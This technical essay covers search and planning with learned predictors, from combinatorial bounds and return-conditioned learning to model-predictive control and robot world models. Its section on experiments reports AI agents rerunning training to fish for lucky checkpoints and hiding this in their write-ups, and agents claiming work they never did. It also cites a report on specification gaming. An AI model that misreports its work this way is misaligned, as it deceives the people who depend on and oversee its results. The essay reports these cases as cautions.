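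The tree is so large because it has a separate endpoint for every path, even when several paths lead to the same situation. In a town, many routes pass through the same junction, and a planner needs to remember only the fastest way of reaching it. Kearns and colleagues point out that if only N₀ situations are reachable, merging the duplicates at each level cuts the tree to about N₀ × H entries. For 1,000 junctions and 40 turns, that is 40,000 entries instead of 10^12. Route planners use this method, which is why they can handle the 3.5 billion routes in the courier example. A builder should therefore count the distinct situations that the plans pass through before concluding that b^H is too large.

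### Planning with a model one can read

Engineers often have more than a sealed simulator. If they have a written model of what each action requires and changes, the black-box bounds do not apply, but planning can still be hard. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, describes the classical planning problem, in which the planner "has perfect predictive powers" and knows the starting situation and the effects of every action. According to the survey, Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Even some versions in which each action has one precondition and one effect are NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but unless P = NP, no method quickly finds one in every case.

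The difficulty arises when a short description defines an enormous world, since 40 yes-or-no facts can distinguish 2^40 situations. If the model lists every situation in a table, a planner can use value iteration, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each situation. The time required grows with the size of the table and the number of steps (the horizon), so this is routine when the table fits in memory and the horizon is a few hundred steps. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) shows that the problem becomes EXPTIME-hard when the horizon is written in binary, which rules out any efficient general method. But a 40-digit binary number can represent a trillion steps, so this result concerns extremely long horizons.

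Some of this hardness lies in predicting outcomes rather than in searching for a plan. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* proves that planning is PSPACE-complete when plans can contain loops, and the proof uses a world with only one action. The action carries out one step of a computation, and the question is whether repeating it ever reaches the goal. The planner has no alternatives to search, so all of the difficulty is in predicting what happens after many steps. A predictor that could return the outcome of the whole plan would answer the question in one query. PSPACE-completeness is therefore weak evidence that search would be hard for a planner with a good long-range predictor. The NP-complete cases are better evidence, because in those cases a plan is easy to check but slow to find. Even those results describe the worst case, and many of the problems that engineers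 meet are much easier.

### What shortens the search

Having many acceptable plans helps only if they make up a large share of the candidates. Infinitely many inputs have hashes that start with 40 zero bits, but only about one input in 10^12 does. If a lock with a million possible codes opened to any of 1,000 of them, finding one would take about 1,000 tries on average, instead of half a million for a single correct code. The share of acceptable plans usually shrinks as plans get longer. If a generator gets each step right with probability q, independently, and every step has to be right, then a plan of H steps is acceptable with probability p = q^H. At q = 0.9, a 50-step plan takes about 190 draws, and at q = 0.5 it takes about 10^15. A task that tolerates a few bad steps, or lets the planner correct them later, takes far fewer draws.

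Subgoals help when the planner can solve each one separately, because the numbers of candidates then add instead of multiplying. A six-digit lock that clicked whenever a single digit was right would take at most 60 tries. A firm with two vans, two parcels and 1,000 possible routes for each parcel can compare 2,000 routes instead of a million pairs. With one van the saving is less certain, since the route to the first address affects how long the second delivery takes. The planner also needs to know when a subgoal is complete, and a predictor that evaluates only finished plans does not provide that information.

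Some problems have structure that nobody has noticed. Designers of hash functions try to remove any pattern that would give an attacker a simpler description of the computation (Aumasson, *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, 2026). Digital signature schemes often depend on cleaner mathematics, which leaves more structure to find. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a weakness in one such scheme, HAWK (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that the weakness was a hidden symmetry that experts had missed in two years of review, and that it cut the work of recovering a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The recovery took about three hours and 42 minutes on one server (SC Media, *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, 2026).

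Neither the number of possible keys nor the test for a correct one had changed. The same project attacked AES, a widely used cipher that is closer in design to a hash function. The model made an attack on a version with seven of the ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack was still impractical. The model found no attack on the full cipher. We can estimate from the number of candidates how much work a blind search would take, but we can't tell from that number alone whether a problem is more like HAWK or AES.

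## Choosing the units of action and the source of candidate plans

When the number of candidates far exceeds the search budget, the builder can still change which plans the generator draws from. Larger actions leave fewer plans to consider, and a generator that has learned from past solutions draws fewer bad ones. Both changes raise p, the success rate per sample, by making some plans rare or impossible to draw, but if the only good plans are among those, p falls, sometimes to zero.

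### Larger units of action

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about how AI systems deliberate, argues that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, owed most of its success to its units of action. AlphaGo planned in whole moves, a few of which can decide a game, and never had to plan the muscle movements that put a stone on the board. Sourbut admits that the claim is partly rhetorical, but counting the possible sequences supports much of it. A Go board has 361 points, so there are at most 361^3, or about 47 million, sequences of three moves. A robot that instead planned a hundred motor commands a second, with three options for each, would have 3^500, or about 10^238, possible sequences for a single five-second move, and hardly any of them would place a stone.

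Even with large units of action, AlphaGo needed a learned policy to pick out promising sequences of moves, because twenty moves with 361 possible points each allow about 10^51 sequences.

If each unit covers k steps and the planner chooses from m units at each point, the number of possible plans changes from b^H to m^(H/k). The courier had 3^20 routes through 20 junctions, or about 3.5 billion. If the dispatcher plans in stretches of five junctions and keeps a list of six good stretches from each place, there are 6^4 routes, or 1,296. This saving comes entirely from leaving out possible stretches, since listing all 3^5 = 243 ways through each five junctions would bring back the original 3.5 billion routes. If each stretch of the best route has an independent 90% chance of being on the list, the planner can find the whole route only 66% of the time, however long it searches.

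The robot planner that searched over hand positions instead of joint movements made the same tradeoff. A unit of action is useful only if something can carry it out reliably and the predictor can forecast its result. Longer units also make the planner wait longer before it can respond to anything unexpected.

### Tightest constraints first

A planner can reject a plan before working it out in full. johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that people seldom plan by listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, a method he calls "babble and prune". To plan a trip to the grocery store, for example, he would first look for a gap in his calendar, because free time is scarce and shops are plentiful. He would then pick a shop near wherever he will be, and leave the exact route until later.

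Suppose a plan combines one of 100 time slots in the week, one of 12 shops, and one of five routes to each shop, which makes 6,000 possible plans. If the calendar leaves three slots free, checking the time first takes 100 checks to find them, 36 to pair them with the shops, and five to compare routes to one suitable shop, for a total of 141. Starting with the shops would take 12 checks that rule nothing out, then 1,200 to check each shop against each slot.

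Looking only at the calendar is an example of relaxation. The planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide its search on the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, which is never longer than a real path. Suppose a program has found a 12-kilometre route, and a second route takes 7 kilometres to reach a junction that is 6 kilometres from the goal in a straight line. The second route would be at least 13 kilometres long in total, so the program can discard every way of finishing it without running the predictor. The standard path-finding algorithm A* uses such distances to decide which junctions to explore first.

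Wentworth also argues that these shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time should check the calendar first whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. If he is right, someone building a planner can work out which constraints are usually tight and reuse that knowledge for many tasks. His evidence comes from everyday reasoning and classical algorithms, though, not from tests of planners on new problems.

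Leon Lang, commenting on the post, asked whether this only moves the babbling somewhere else. He noted that a program that lists the open shops still has to search a database of shops, and recalled that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen had described searching fairly exhaustively in some positions. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work lies in breaking a big problem into small ones. The grocery example supports his reply, since all 141 checks are generate-and-test. It is harder to answer Lang's other objection, that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction because the planner must already know which constraints it can ignore and still learn something useful.

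The method can also fail after a good start. All three free slots may fall after closing time, and the planner then has to go back to the calendar. In a maze, a search that heads straight for the goal will run into dead ends if the goal lies just behind a long wall. A combination lock that responds only to complete codes gives the planner no constraint to check first, and neither does a predictor that hides its workings and returns only final outcomes.

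### Proposals from past solutions

Sometimes one proposal is enough. In another comment on Wentworth's post, Sourbut gave the example of fitting a line to data by least squares, where a practised person remembers the formula, checks that it applies and uses it. A network can learn to make such proposals from recorded solutions. In the earlier 50-step plan, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 95% would cut the number of draws needed from about 190 to 13.

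A planner can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, such as the quickest way from the depot to the ring road. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, observed that stored solutions and relaxation both work by finding the closest problem that is easy to solve. Imitation goes wrong when the closest recorded problem isn't close enough, as when recordings made Gao and colleagues' robot planner worse on one of its tasks.

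Hard problems may have no useful records. Sourbut expects this when a problem has many dimensions, few examples and no ready-made set of consequential actions. A system would then have to run experiments to gain the experience it needs to make good proposals. He calls this part of his argument shaky, but it is a reason to ask how well current AI systems learn from their own experiments.

### Conditioning on success

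A predictor trained on records of plans and outcomes can also propose plans. Instead of asking what would follow from a plan, the builder asks which plans came before good outcomes. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

P(plan) is how often the plan appears in the records, and P(success | plan) is what an ordinary predictor returns. P(success) is p, the success rate of a plan drawn at random from the records. Calculating it exactly means adding P(plan) × P(success | plan) over every plan, which is the exhaustive search the builder wanted to avoid. The builder could instead draw plans until one succeeds, which samples exactly from P(plan | success) but takes as long as blind search. For a hash that starts with 40 zero bits, that is about 10^12 tries.

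Choosing one action at a time doesn't get around this. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the probability of taking action a in situation s as:

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return, the total reward over the whole plan, and β is the behaviour in the records. The formula raises the probability of actions that tended to precede the requested return. A network can apply it quickly, but only after learning how often each action led to that return. On a six-digit lock, the right first digit followed by random guesses succeeds on average once in 100,000 tries, while a wrong first digit never succeeds. A network would need records of the lock opening to learn which digit to choose.

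Methods of this kind, of which the Decision Transformer is the best known, learn to predict actions from the situation and the return, then act by asking for a high return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, the result falls short of the requested return by at most:

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In this formula, ε is the chance that a step does not go as expected, α is the share of records with the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each worth a reward of at most 1. Each reward must also be subtracted from the requested return as it arrives. If steps always go as expected and the best possible return appears in the records, the shortfall is zero. But the guarantee weakens quickly. With ten steps, a 0.1% chance that each does not go as expected, and a requested return found in 1% of records, the bound on the shortfall is 10.2, which exceeds the largest possible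 total reward of 10.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, a poor plan can turn out well by luck. Suppose half the recorded couriers took the ring road, which always left 18 minutes to spare. The other half used a level crossing, which left 20 minutes one time in ten and none otherwise. Every courier who had 20 minutes to spare had used the crossing, so a generator asked for a plan that leaves 20 minutes always proposes the crossing, even though it leaves only two minutes on average. If asked for 18 minutes instead, the generator proposes the ring road.

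Sometimes no request to the generator will fix this. Suppose couriers made 10% of trips by a route that is on time 90% of the time, and the other 90% by a route that is on time only 10% of the time. Each route then accounts for 9% of all trips as on-time trips, so the on-time trips split evenly between the two. A generator asked for an on-time trip picks the worse route half the time, because its choices also reflect how often couriers took each route, and it arrives on time on 50% of trips. If the records are unconfounded, a planner can use an ordinary predictor trained on them to estimate each route's chance of being on time, at 90% and 10%, and always pick the better route.

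Problems can also arise in a world without chance. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first choice leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, the right action earns 1 point, but the recorded behaviour takes it only a tenth of the time. In the worse branch, the right action earns half a point, and the recorded behaviour takes it half the time. Reaching k points requires k right actions in the better branch, which has probability 0.1^k, and 2k in the worse branch, which has probability 0.25^k. A total of five points is therefore about 98 times as likely to come from the worse branch. Over H steps, the worse branch can earn at most H/2 points, so only a higher total identifies the better branch. Any particular total that high appears in a record with probability at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion for 20 steps.

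Dynamic programming works backwards through individual steps and needs only enough records of each step. It can combine the good parts of different records, which is called stitching. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, explain why ordinary return conditioning generally can't do this. If the requested return has to match one achieved in a record, and then decrease at each step as it did in that record, the result can be no better than the best record.

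Suppose one courier took 10 minutes from the depot to the market and 25 from there to the address, while another took 30 and 15. With ordinary conditioning, the planner's target is the best recorded total, 35 minutes, and it copies the first trip. Liu and colleagues' method resets the target at each point to the best remaining time that anyone achieved from there. At the market the target becomes 15 minutes, so the planner follows the second courier from there, for a total of 25.

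Earlier fixes, which relabelled the recorded returns using a learned value function or let the model ignore part of its history, achieved some stitching in experiments. Liu and colleagues proved that their version is at least as good as ordinary conditioning, but it can still miss the best combination. If the first courier had taken 40 minutes on the second leg, the best total at the depot would be the second courier's 45 minutes, so the method would start with the slow 30-minute leg and never find the 25-minute route. A version that looks several steps ahead can find it. None of these methods can use a stretch of route that is missing from the recorded data.

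*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same formula to several kinds of return at once, so a user could ask for a trip that is both fast and safe. Each extra requirement leaves fewer matching records to learn from.

### Asking what a skilled person would do

A builder can condition on skill instead of success by asking a language model how an expert would approach the problem. This is useful when nobody has succeeded. For example, the records contain a great deal of work by good oncologists, even though they contain no cures for most cancers. Conditioning on skill also selects less for luck than conditioning on a single good outcome, because people usually earn a reputation for skill over many attempts.

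Taking candidate plans from a model that imitates experts lowers the best performance a planner can reach. If experts solve a kind of problem one time in a thousand, a perfect imitation will also need about a thousand attempts. The imitation may do worse than the expert when the expert relied on facts the model doesn't have, as in the game with the prize and the frog. If a predictor can check proposals, the planner can do better than the typical expert by drawing many and keeping the best.

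### Searching over ideas

Drawing many proposals helps less if they all contain the same mistake. Suppose a language model repeats one approach to each problem, and that approach is right for 40% of problems. The model will solve 40% of them whether it makes one attempt or a thousand. A second model picks a new approach on each attempt, with a 10% chance of being right each time. It solves 10% of problems on the first attempt, but 88% within 20 attempts.

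In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) took 75 programming problems that GPT-4o-mini solved some of the time. They asked it to describe five solution ideas in words for each problem, then to write 25 programs based on each idea. For most ideas, nearly all the programs worked or nearly all failed. Success therefore depended mostly on the idea, and sampling more programs from a bad one rarely helped.

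Their method, PlanSearch, varies the ideas deliberately:

1. Ask the model for observations about the problem, usually three to six.
2. Form every combination of up to two observations (four observations give 11 combinations, including the empty one), and ask for further observations based on each.
3. Combine these in the same way, and ask for a solution in words based on each combination.
4. Tell the model that the solution is wrong, and ask for criticism and a second solution.
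5. Turn each solution into pseudocode, and then into a program.

The observations don't have to be correct, since their purpose is to push the model towards different ideas. Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on competitive programming problems published after its training data ended. With 200 attempts per problem, ordinary sampling produced at least one correct program for 55.6% of the problems. Writing down an idea before each program raised this to 70.2%, and PlanSearch raised it to 77.0%. Methods gained more from extra attempts when their programs were more diverse, as measured by how often a model judged two random programs to use different ideas.

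PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt because it spread the attempts over more ideas, so it needs a good way to choose among the attempts. In programming, the public tests supplied with each problem can be used as a filter, which brought PlanSearch to 77.1% with only 20 submissions. A generator of business plans would have no such tests for filtering its candidates.

The models in that study are several generations old, and many newer ones reason at length before they answer. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Reasoning models proposed a wider range of ideas than models without extended reasoning, which kept proposing similar ones. Newer models may therefore produce on their own some of the variety that PlanSearch added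 from outside. But no model proposed a null hypothesis, that an effect does not exist, unless asked, although people do so more freely. Automated judges also agreed only weakly with the scientists, so a builder should be wary of using one model to select among another's ideas.

Other recent results differ on which part of an idea models get wrong. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the field's broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The two tests measure different things, and an excellent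 proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 scores badly in *IdeaTaste*, so that result is weaker evidence that the approaches themselves were poor.

A builder who doesn't know which of two generators suits a task can draw half the candidate plans from each. This takes at most twice as many draws as the better generator would need alone for the same coverage. The extra draws are worthwhile when the worse generator might never produce a good plan.

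### When each candidate takes an experiment

The quality of the ideas matters most when each one takes hours of computing to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a case. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time but not the internet. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had developed SDPO recently, and neither model had seen it.

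On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Its technique also made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models could write the code and run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, but neither found a new idea that worked. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to.

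A better idea alone would not have been enough, though. Newer models that had evidently memorised details of SDPO still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. In planning terms, the model had a good candidate plan but discarded it, either because it implemented the plan incorrectly or because it read too much into a few bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the original paper. Owen and Bye conclude that finding ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

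The models' judgement of their own results was also unreliable. Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, so an apparent improvement could be luck. If run-to-run noise is normally distributed, the best of ten runs of a useless change will look, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

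The study covers one research problem and a few models, but a broader test found similar trouble after the idea stage. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories drew on their own unpublished work to give nine AI agents directions for follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they had never done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.

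Agents have done better where scores come back quickly and are hard to dispute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. Each solution was scored over 200 runs, so luck had far less effect on the results. A builder whose experiments are too expensive to repeat that many times should set aside part of the budget for rerunning the apparent winner, and should not let the agent that proposed it choose which runs to count.

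## Planning a few steps ahead and replanning

A robot can usually carry out part of a plan, look at the result and plan again, so the plan doesn't have to be right all the way to the end. Model-predictive control (MPC) is the standard way of planning like this. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted score over the next H steps.
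3. Carry out the first action, or the first few.
4. Go back to step 1 and plan another H steps from the new situation.

According to *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022), the method dates from the late 1960s and first appeared in print in 1978. Engineers have since used it to run chemical plants, steer vehicles and control humanoid robots.

Replanning can make up for a predictor that is always wrong, even if the predictor never improves. Suppose a predictor overstates every movement of a robot's hand by 10%, and the hand has to move 100 cm. The first plan is predicted to cover the whole distance but leaves the hand 9.1 cm short. The second plan starts from the hand's actual position and leaves it 0.8 cm short, and a third leaves it less than a millimetre short.

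### Random shooting and the cross-entropy method

Random shooting is generate-and-rank inside this loop. The planner draws perhaps 1,000 random action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best score. At the next step it draws 1,000 new sequences.

Many planners in 2026 run the cross-entropy method with the same settings, including those of Gao and colleagues and the ones that Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*:

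1. Give every number in the plan a normal distribution, usually with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in units that match the spread of the recorded actions.
2. Draw 300 plans from these distributions.
3. Run the predictor on each plan and score how close the predicted result is to the goal.
4. Keep the best 30 plans, called the elites, and reset each mean and standard deviation to match them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 30 rounds, then return the final mean as the plan.

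On Push-T, the block-pushing task, a plan has 25 movements in two dimensions, or 50 numbers. The predictor handles five movements per step, so scoring 9,000 plans takes 45,000 steps.

Planners differ in how much of a plan they carry out before replanning. The planner in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) carries out the whole sequence, and it uses only 10 rounds on tasks other than Push-T. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) makes one movement and then plans again.

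### Why such simple search works

In these tasks, a slightly better plan usually gets a slightly better score. Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction and every number in the plan affects it equally. Keeping the best tenth of the candidates then moves the centre of the search about 1.75 standard deviations in that direction each round. With m numbers in the plan, each number moves 1.75/√m standard deviations, which is 0.55 for 10 numbers and 0.25 for 50. Adding numbers to the plan therefore slows this search, but far less than it slows a blind search.

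The spread of the candidates also shrinks each round. When the planner is choosing a single number, each round's spread is about 41% of the previous round's, so the centre can move only about three of the original standard deviations in total, however many rounds the planner runs. If the initial spread is too small, the search may never reach a good plan.

Yin and colleagues found this kind of problem in published planners that drew all five movements in a block independently, so the movements partly cancelled out. The average movement over a block had a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the recorded data. Yin and colleagues instead drew one movement per block and held it for all five steps, which cut a Push-T plan from 50 numbers to 10. Failures across three predictors and three tasks fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, with the predictors, scores and number of candidates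 unchanged.

Further tests suggest that the gain came from the wider exploration rather than from the smaller number of dimensions. The gain disappeared when the search drew one movement per block from the original, narrower spread. It remained when a later stage of the search let the movements within each block vary again.

Feedback also lets the planner work without the best plan. On two navigation tasks, a second and third round of planning cut the original planners' failures from 179 to 33 in 600 episodes. Howell and colleagues argue that improving a plan more than once before measuring the situation again usually makes no sense, because the problem has already changed. They compare predictive control to surfing rather than mountain climbing, since the planner only has to stay near a good plan as that plan shifts.

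### Planning with a physics simulator

Howell and colleagues built a very simple planner on this idea, called predictive sampling. At each update, it makes nine randomly changed copies of its current plan, runs all ten plans in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and keeps the best one as the starting point for the next update.

They tested it on a simulated humanoid with 21 controls. The plan set each control at three points in time and filled in the values between them, so it had 63 numbers. With ten candidates per update, the humanoid stood up from the floor and got back up after being knocked over. The same method made a four-legged robot climb a steep slope and a robot hand turn a cube to a chosen orientation. Each update took 1 to 20 milliseconds, so the planner tried 500 to 10,000 candidates a second.

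This is strong evidence that simple search can work well with an accurate predictor, though Howell and colleagues describe the behaviour without giving success rates. The simulator also has to run much faster than real time. MuJoCo can simulate the humanoid 4,000 times faster than real time on a single processor thread, but no comparable simulator exists for cloth or fluids.

Real robots add errors that testing more candidates can't fix. In *Do My Samples Help?*, Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) used MuJoCo to control a real robot arm and asked how best to use a fixed amount of computing. In one task, the arm pushed a T-shaped block after a moving target and often hid the block from the camera. Testing 600 candidates from each of 16 possible block positions worked better than testing 9,600 candidates from a single best guess of its position.

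In another task, the arm balanced a ball on a plate while the ball followed a moving target. The simulated ball rolled too slowly at first, so the arm reacted too late. Running the simulation for 12 extra steps before scoring let the ball pick up its proper motion, and the arm then kept the real ball on target for two minutes. Without those steps, the arm could not track the target reliably, even with more candidates and twice as many plans per second.

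Moderate errors in the assumed mass or friction did little harm in either task when the system replanned 10 or 20 times per second. They mattered much more when the arm had to hit a puck once and let it slide to a target. The arm could not correct the puck's path after the hit, so a wrong estimate of friction made it miss by a wide margin. Dierking and colleagues improved its aim by comparing each slide with the simulator's predictions and narrowing the range of friction values.

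Replanning helps just as little once a robot has dropped something into a pit. The planner in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) therefore searches for a main plan and an alternative together, which doubles the number of actions it has to choose.

### Planning with learned predictors

V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor from Meta, learned the effects of a robot arm's movements from about 62 hours of video. To choose a movement, it compares the predicted result of each candidate with a photograph of the goal, both in compressed form. It plans only one movement ahead, evaluating 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, and takes 16 seconds per movement.

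In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm reached the position in the photograph every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and carried each to a new position in 75%. For reaching, the score changed smoothly with the direction of movement and was best near the correct direction, which suits the cross-entropy method.

The speed of the predictor mattered too. Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per movement even with a tenth as many candidates. It reached the goal position in 80% of trials but never succeeded in picking up an object and placing it.

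Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a much larger predictor, with 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given one photograph of the finished task, it succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. A version half that size succeeded in 60%, 30% and 21%, respectively.

### How prediction errors compound

An error at one step changes the situation from which the predictor forecasts the next step. We can bound the total error by measuring each step's error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that in every situation the plan can reach, the predictor's distribution for the next situation is within ε of the true one. Suppose also that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the scorer calculates correctly from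 the situation and the action.

- Picture the real run and the predicted run side by side, starting from the same situation. At each step they can stay together with probability at least 1 − ε.
- After t steps, the chance that they have separated is at most tε.
- Their rewards can differ only if they have separated, and then by at most 1. The expected reward after t steps is therefore off by at most tε.
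- The plan earns its first reward at t = 0 and its last at t = H − 1, so the total error is at most ε × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the predicted value can be off by about 1.2 out of a possible 50 when H = 50, and by about 125 out of 500 when H = 500. The earlier bound on selection loss implies that a planner with a 50-step horizon could choose a plan about 2.4 points worse than the best candidate.

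Most robot predictors return one forecast instead of probabilities, and total variation treats a forecast that is a millimetre off as completely wrong. For these predictors it is better to track distance. Suppose each step adds an error of at most δ, and the real system multiplies any existing difference by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most:

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If each step adds 0.1 mm of error and L is 1, the error after 50 steps is at most 5 mm. If L is 1.1, it can reach 116 mm, and if L is 0.9, it never exceeds 1 mm. A pole balanced on end magnifies small differences as it tips, while a heavily damped arm shrinks them. A predictor with the same error per step can therefore support a much longer horizon for the arm than for the pole.

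Each new observation removes the prediction error that has built up so far, but it does not make the forecast for the end of the next plan any more accurate. A planner that replans often can therefore still rank long plans badly.

### Choosing the horizon

A longer horizon lets the planner account for later consequences, but it also adds prediction error, computing time and more actions to search over. A builder can test several horizons on tasks with known good plans and use the shortest that performs about as well as the longer ones.

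Training can make longer horizons usable. Zholus and colleagues tested their predictors on a simulated task in which an arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance. When the models were trained on forecasts of only two steps, larger ones often did worse than smaller ones. When the last phase of training used ten-step forecasts and sharper images, prediction error fell and success rose reliably as training compute increased. With models of fewer than 300 million parameters, the arm still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

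A planner can also add an estimate of what will happen after the horizon ends. With r for the predicted reward at each step, γ for the discount on later rewards, and V for the estimated value of the final situation, the score of a plan is:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V

The planner in *HaM-World* (2026) uses this formula with a horizon of six steps. If γ is 0.9, the weight on V is 0.53 after six steps and 0.12 after twenty. A longer horizon therefore makes the score depend less on V and more on the predictor. If V were exact, looking one step ahead would be enough, but a planner usually has to learn V from experience.

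### Goals that need a detour

Many robot planners score a plan only by how close it ends to the goal. That distance is a rough estimate of value, and it is badly wrong when the robot first has to move away from the goal.

Suppose a courier stands on a riverbank, 100 metres from an address on the other side, and the only bridge is 3 km upstream. Walking to the bridge, across it and back takes 6.1 km. The courier is closer to the address than at the start only in the last 100 metres. A planner that scores routes by their final straight-line distance to the address must therefore look more than 6 km ahead before any route beats standing still. Replanning doesn't help if each new plan looks no further ahead than the last.

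Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere involves this kind of detour, since the hand has to reach the object before carrying it to the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC did well at this when people gave it photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested it with only the final photograph, then added a second predictor that forecasts in longer steps. An upper planner uses this predictor to search over a few long steps, and the first predicted situation becomes the goal for the ordinary planner.

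| Planner | Photographs supplied | Cup placed | Box placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | three | 80% | 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | one | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with an upper planner | one | 70% | 60% |

The same approach helped on Push-T, with a predictor called DINO-WM. The ordinary planner succeeded 84% of the time when the goal was 25 movements away, 55% at 50 movements and 17% at 75. Adding an upper planner raised these rates to 89%, 78% and 61%.

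Adding an upper planner can also make things worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added one to LeWorldModel (LeWM), a smaller predictor. Without it, LeWM's success rate on Push-T was 94.0%, 52.7% and 18.0% over the same three distances. With it, the rate fell to 89.3%, 38.7% and 15.3%. The upper planner's search had found intermediate goals that the lower planner could not use, even though the upper predictor forecast excellent results from them. At 50 movements, the success rate was 73.3% when the intermediate goals were taken from real recordings.

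Caselli and colleagues then restricted the upper search to long steps close to those in the recordings. The best versions reached 64.0% at 50 movements and 32.7% at 75. Choosing all the intermediate goals at the start and keeping to them worked best at 50 movements, but repeatedly choosing new ones worked better at 75.

### How much search a planner can do without

The usual 9,000 candidates are often more than a planner needs. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of five learned predictors and four simulated tasks. For each combination, they started with a small search and compared it with the full search on the same starting positions and goals, using up to 100 trials. They enlarged the small search until they were 95% confident that its success rate was no more than two percentage points below that of the full search. They then tested the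 chosen size on 100 new trials.

On average, 30% of the full search was enough. The amount needed ranged from 3.3%, a single round of 300 candidates, to 80% for LeWM and one other predictor on a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target. In 14 of the 16 combinations, success on the new trials was at most two points lower with the reduced search than with the full search, and the largest drop was six points.

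Three of the four smallest searches used INTACT, a system that starts its search from a learned policy's proposal. On Push-T, that policy succeeded in 83% of trials without any search. Excluding INTACT raises the average to 37%, so part of the reduction in search comes from a better source of candidates. More search hurt INTACT on the arm task, where it succeeded in all 100 trials with 300 candidates but only 85 with 9,000.

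The smaller searches did not find the same plans as the full ones. On Push-T, INTACT succeeded in 96% of trials with either 8 or 30 search rounds, yet the first block of movements differed between the two in every trial. A builder should therefore judge a smaller search by task success rather than by whether it reproduces the full search's plan.

The method can stop too early. In two cases, Li and colleagues accepted a smaller search after 20 trials, with a calculated confidence of about 96%. When they included all 100 trials, the confidence fell to 51% in one case and 80% in the other. Some planners also keep improving with more candidates. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) reports this for its two-level planner.

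Several planners reprocess the same camera image and goal in every round. Processing them once per plan is a safer way to save time because it leaves the search unchanged. With one predictor, this cut the time for a full search from 11.5 seconds to 4.7, and the planner chose exactly the same actions.

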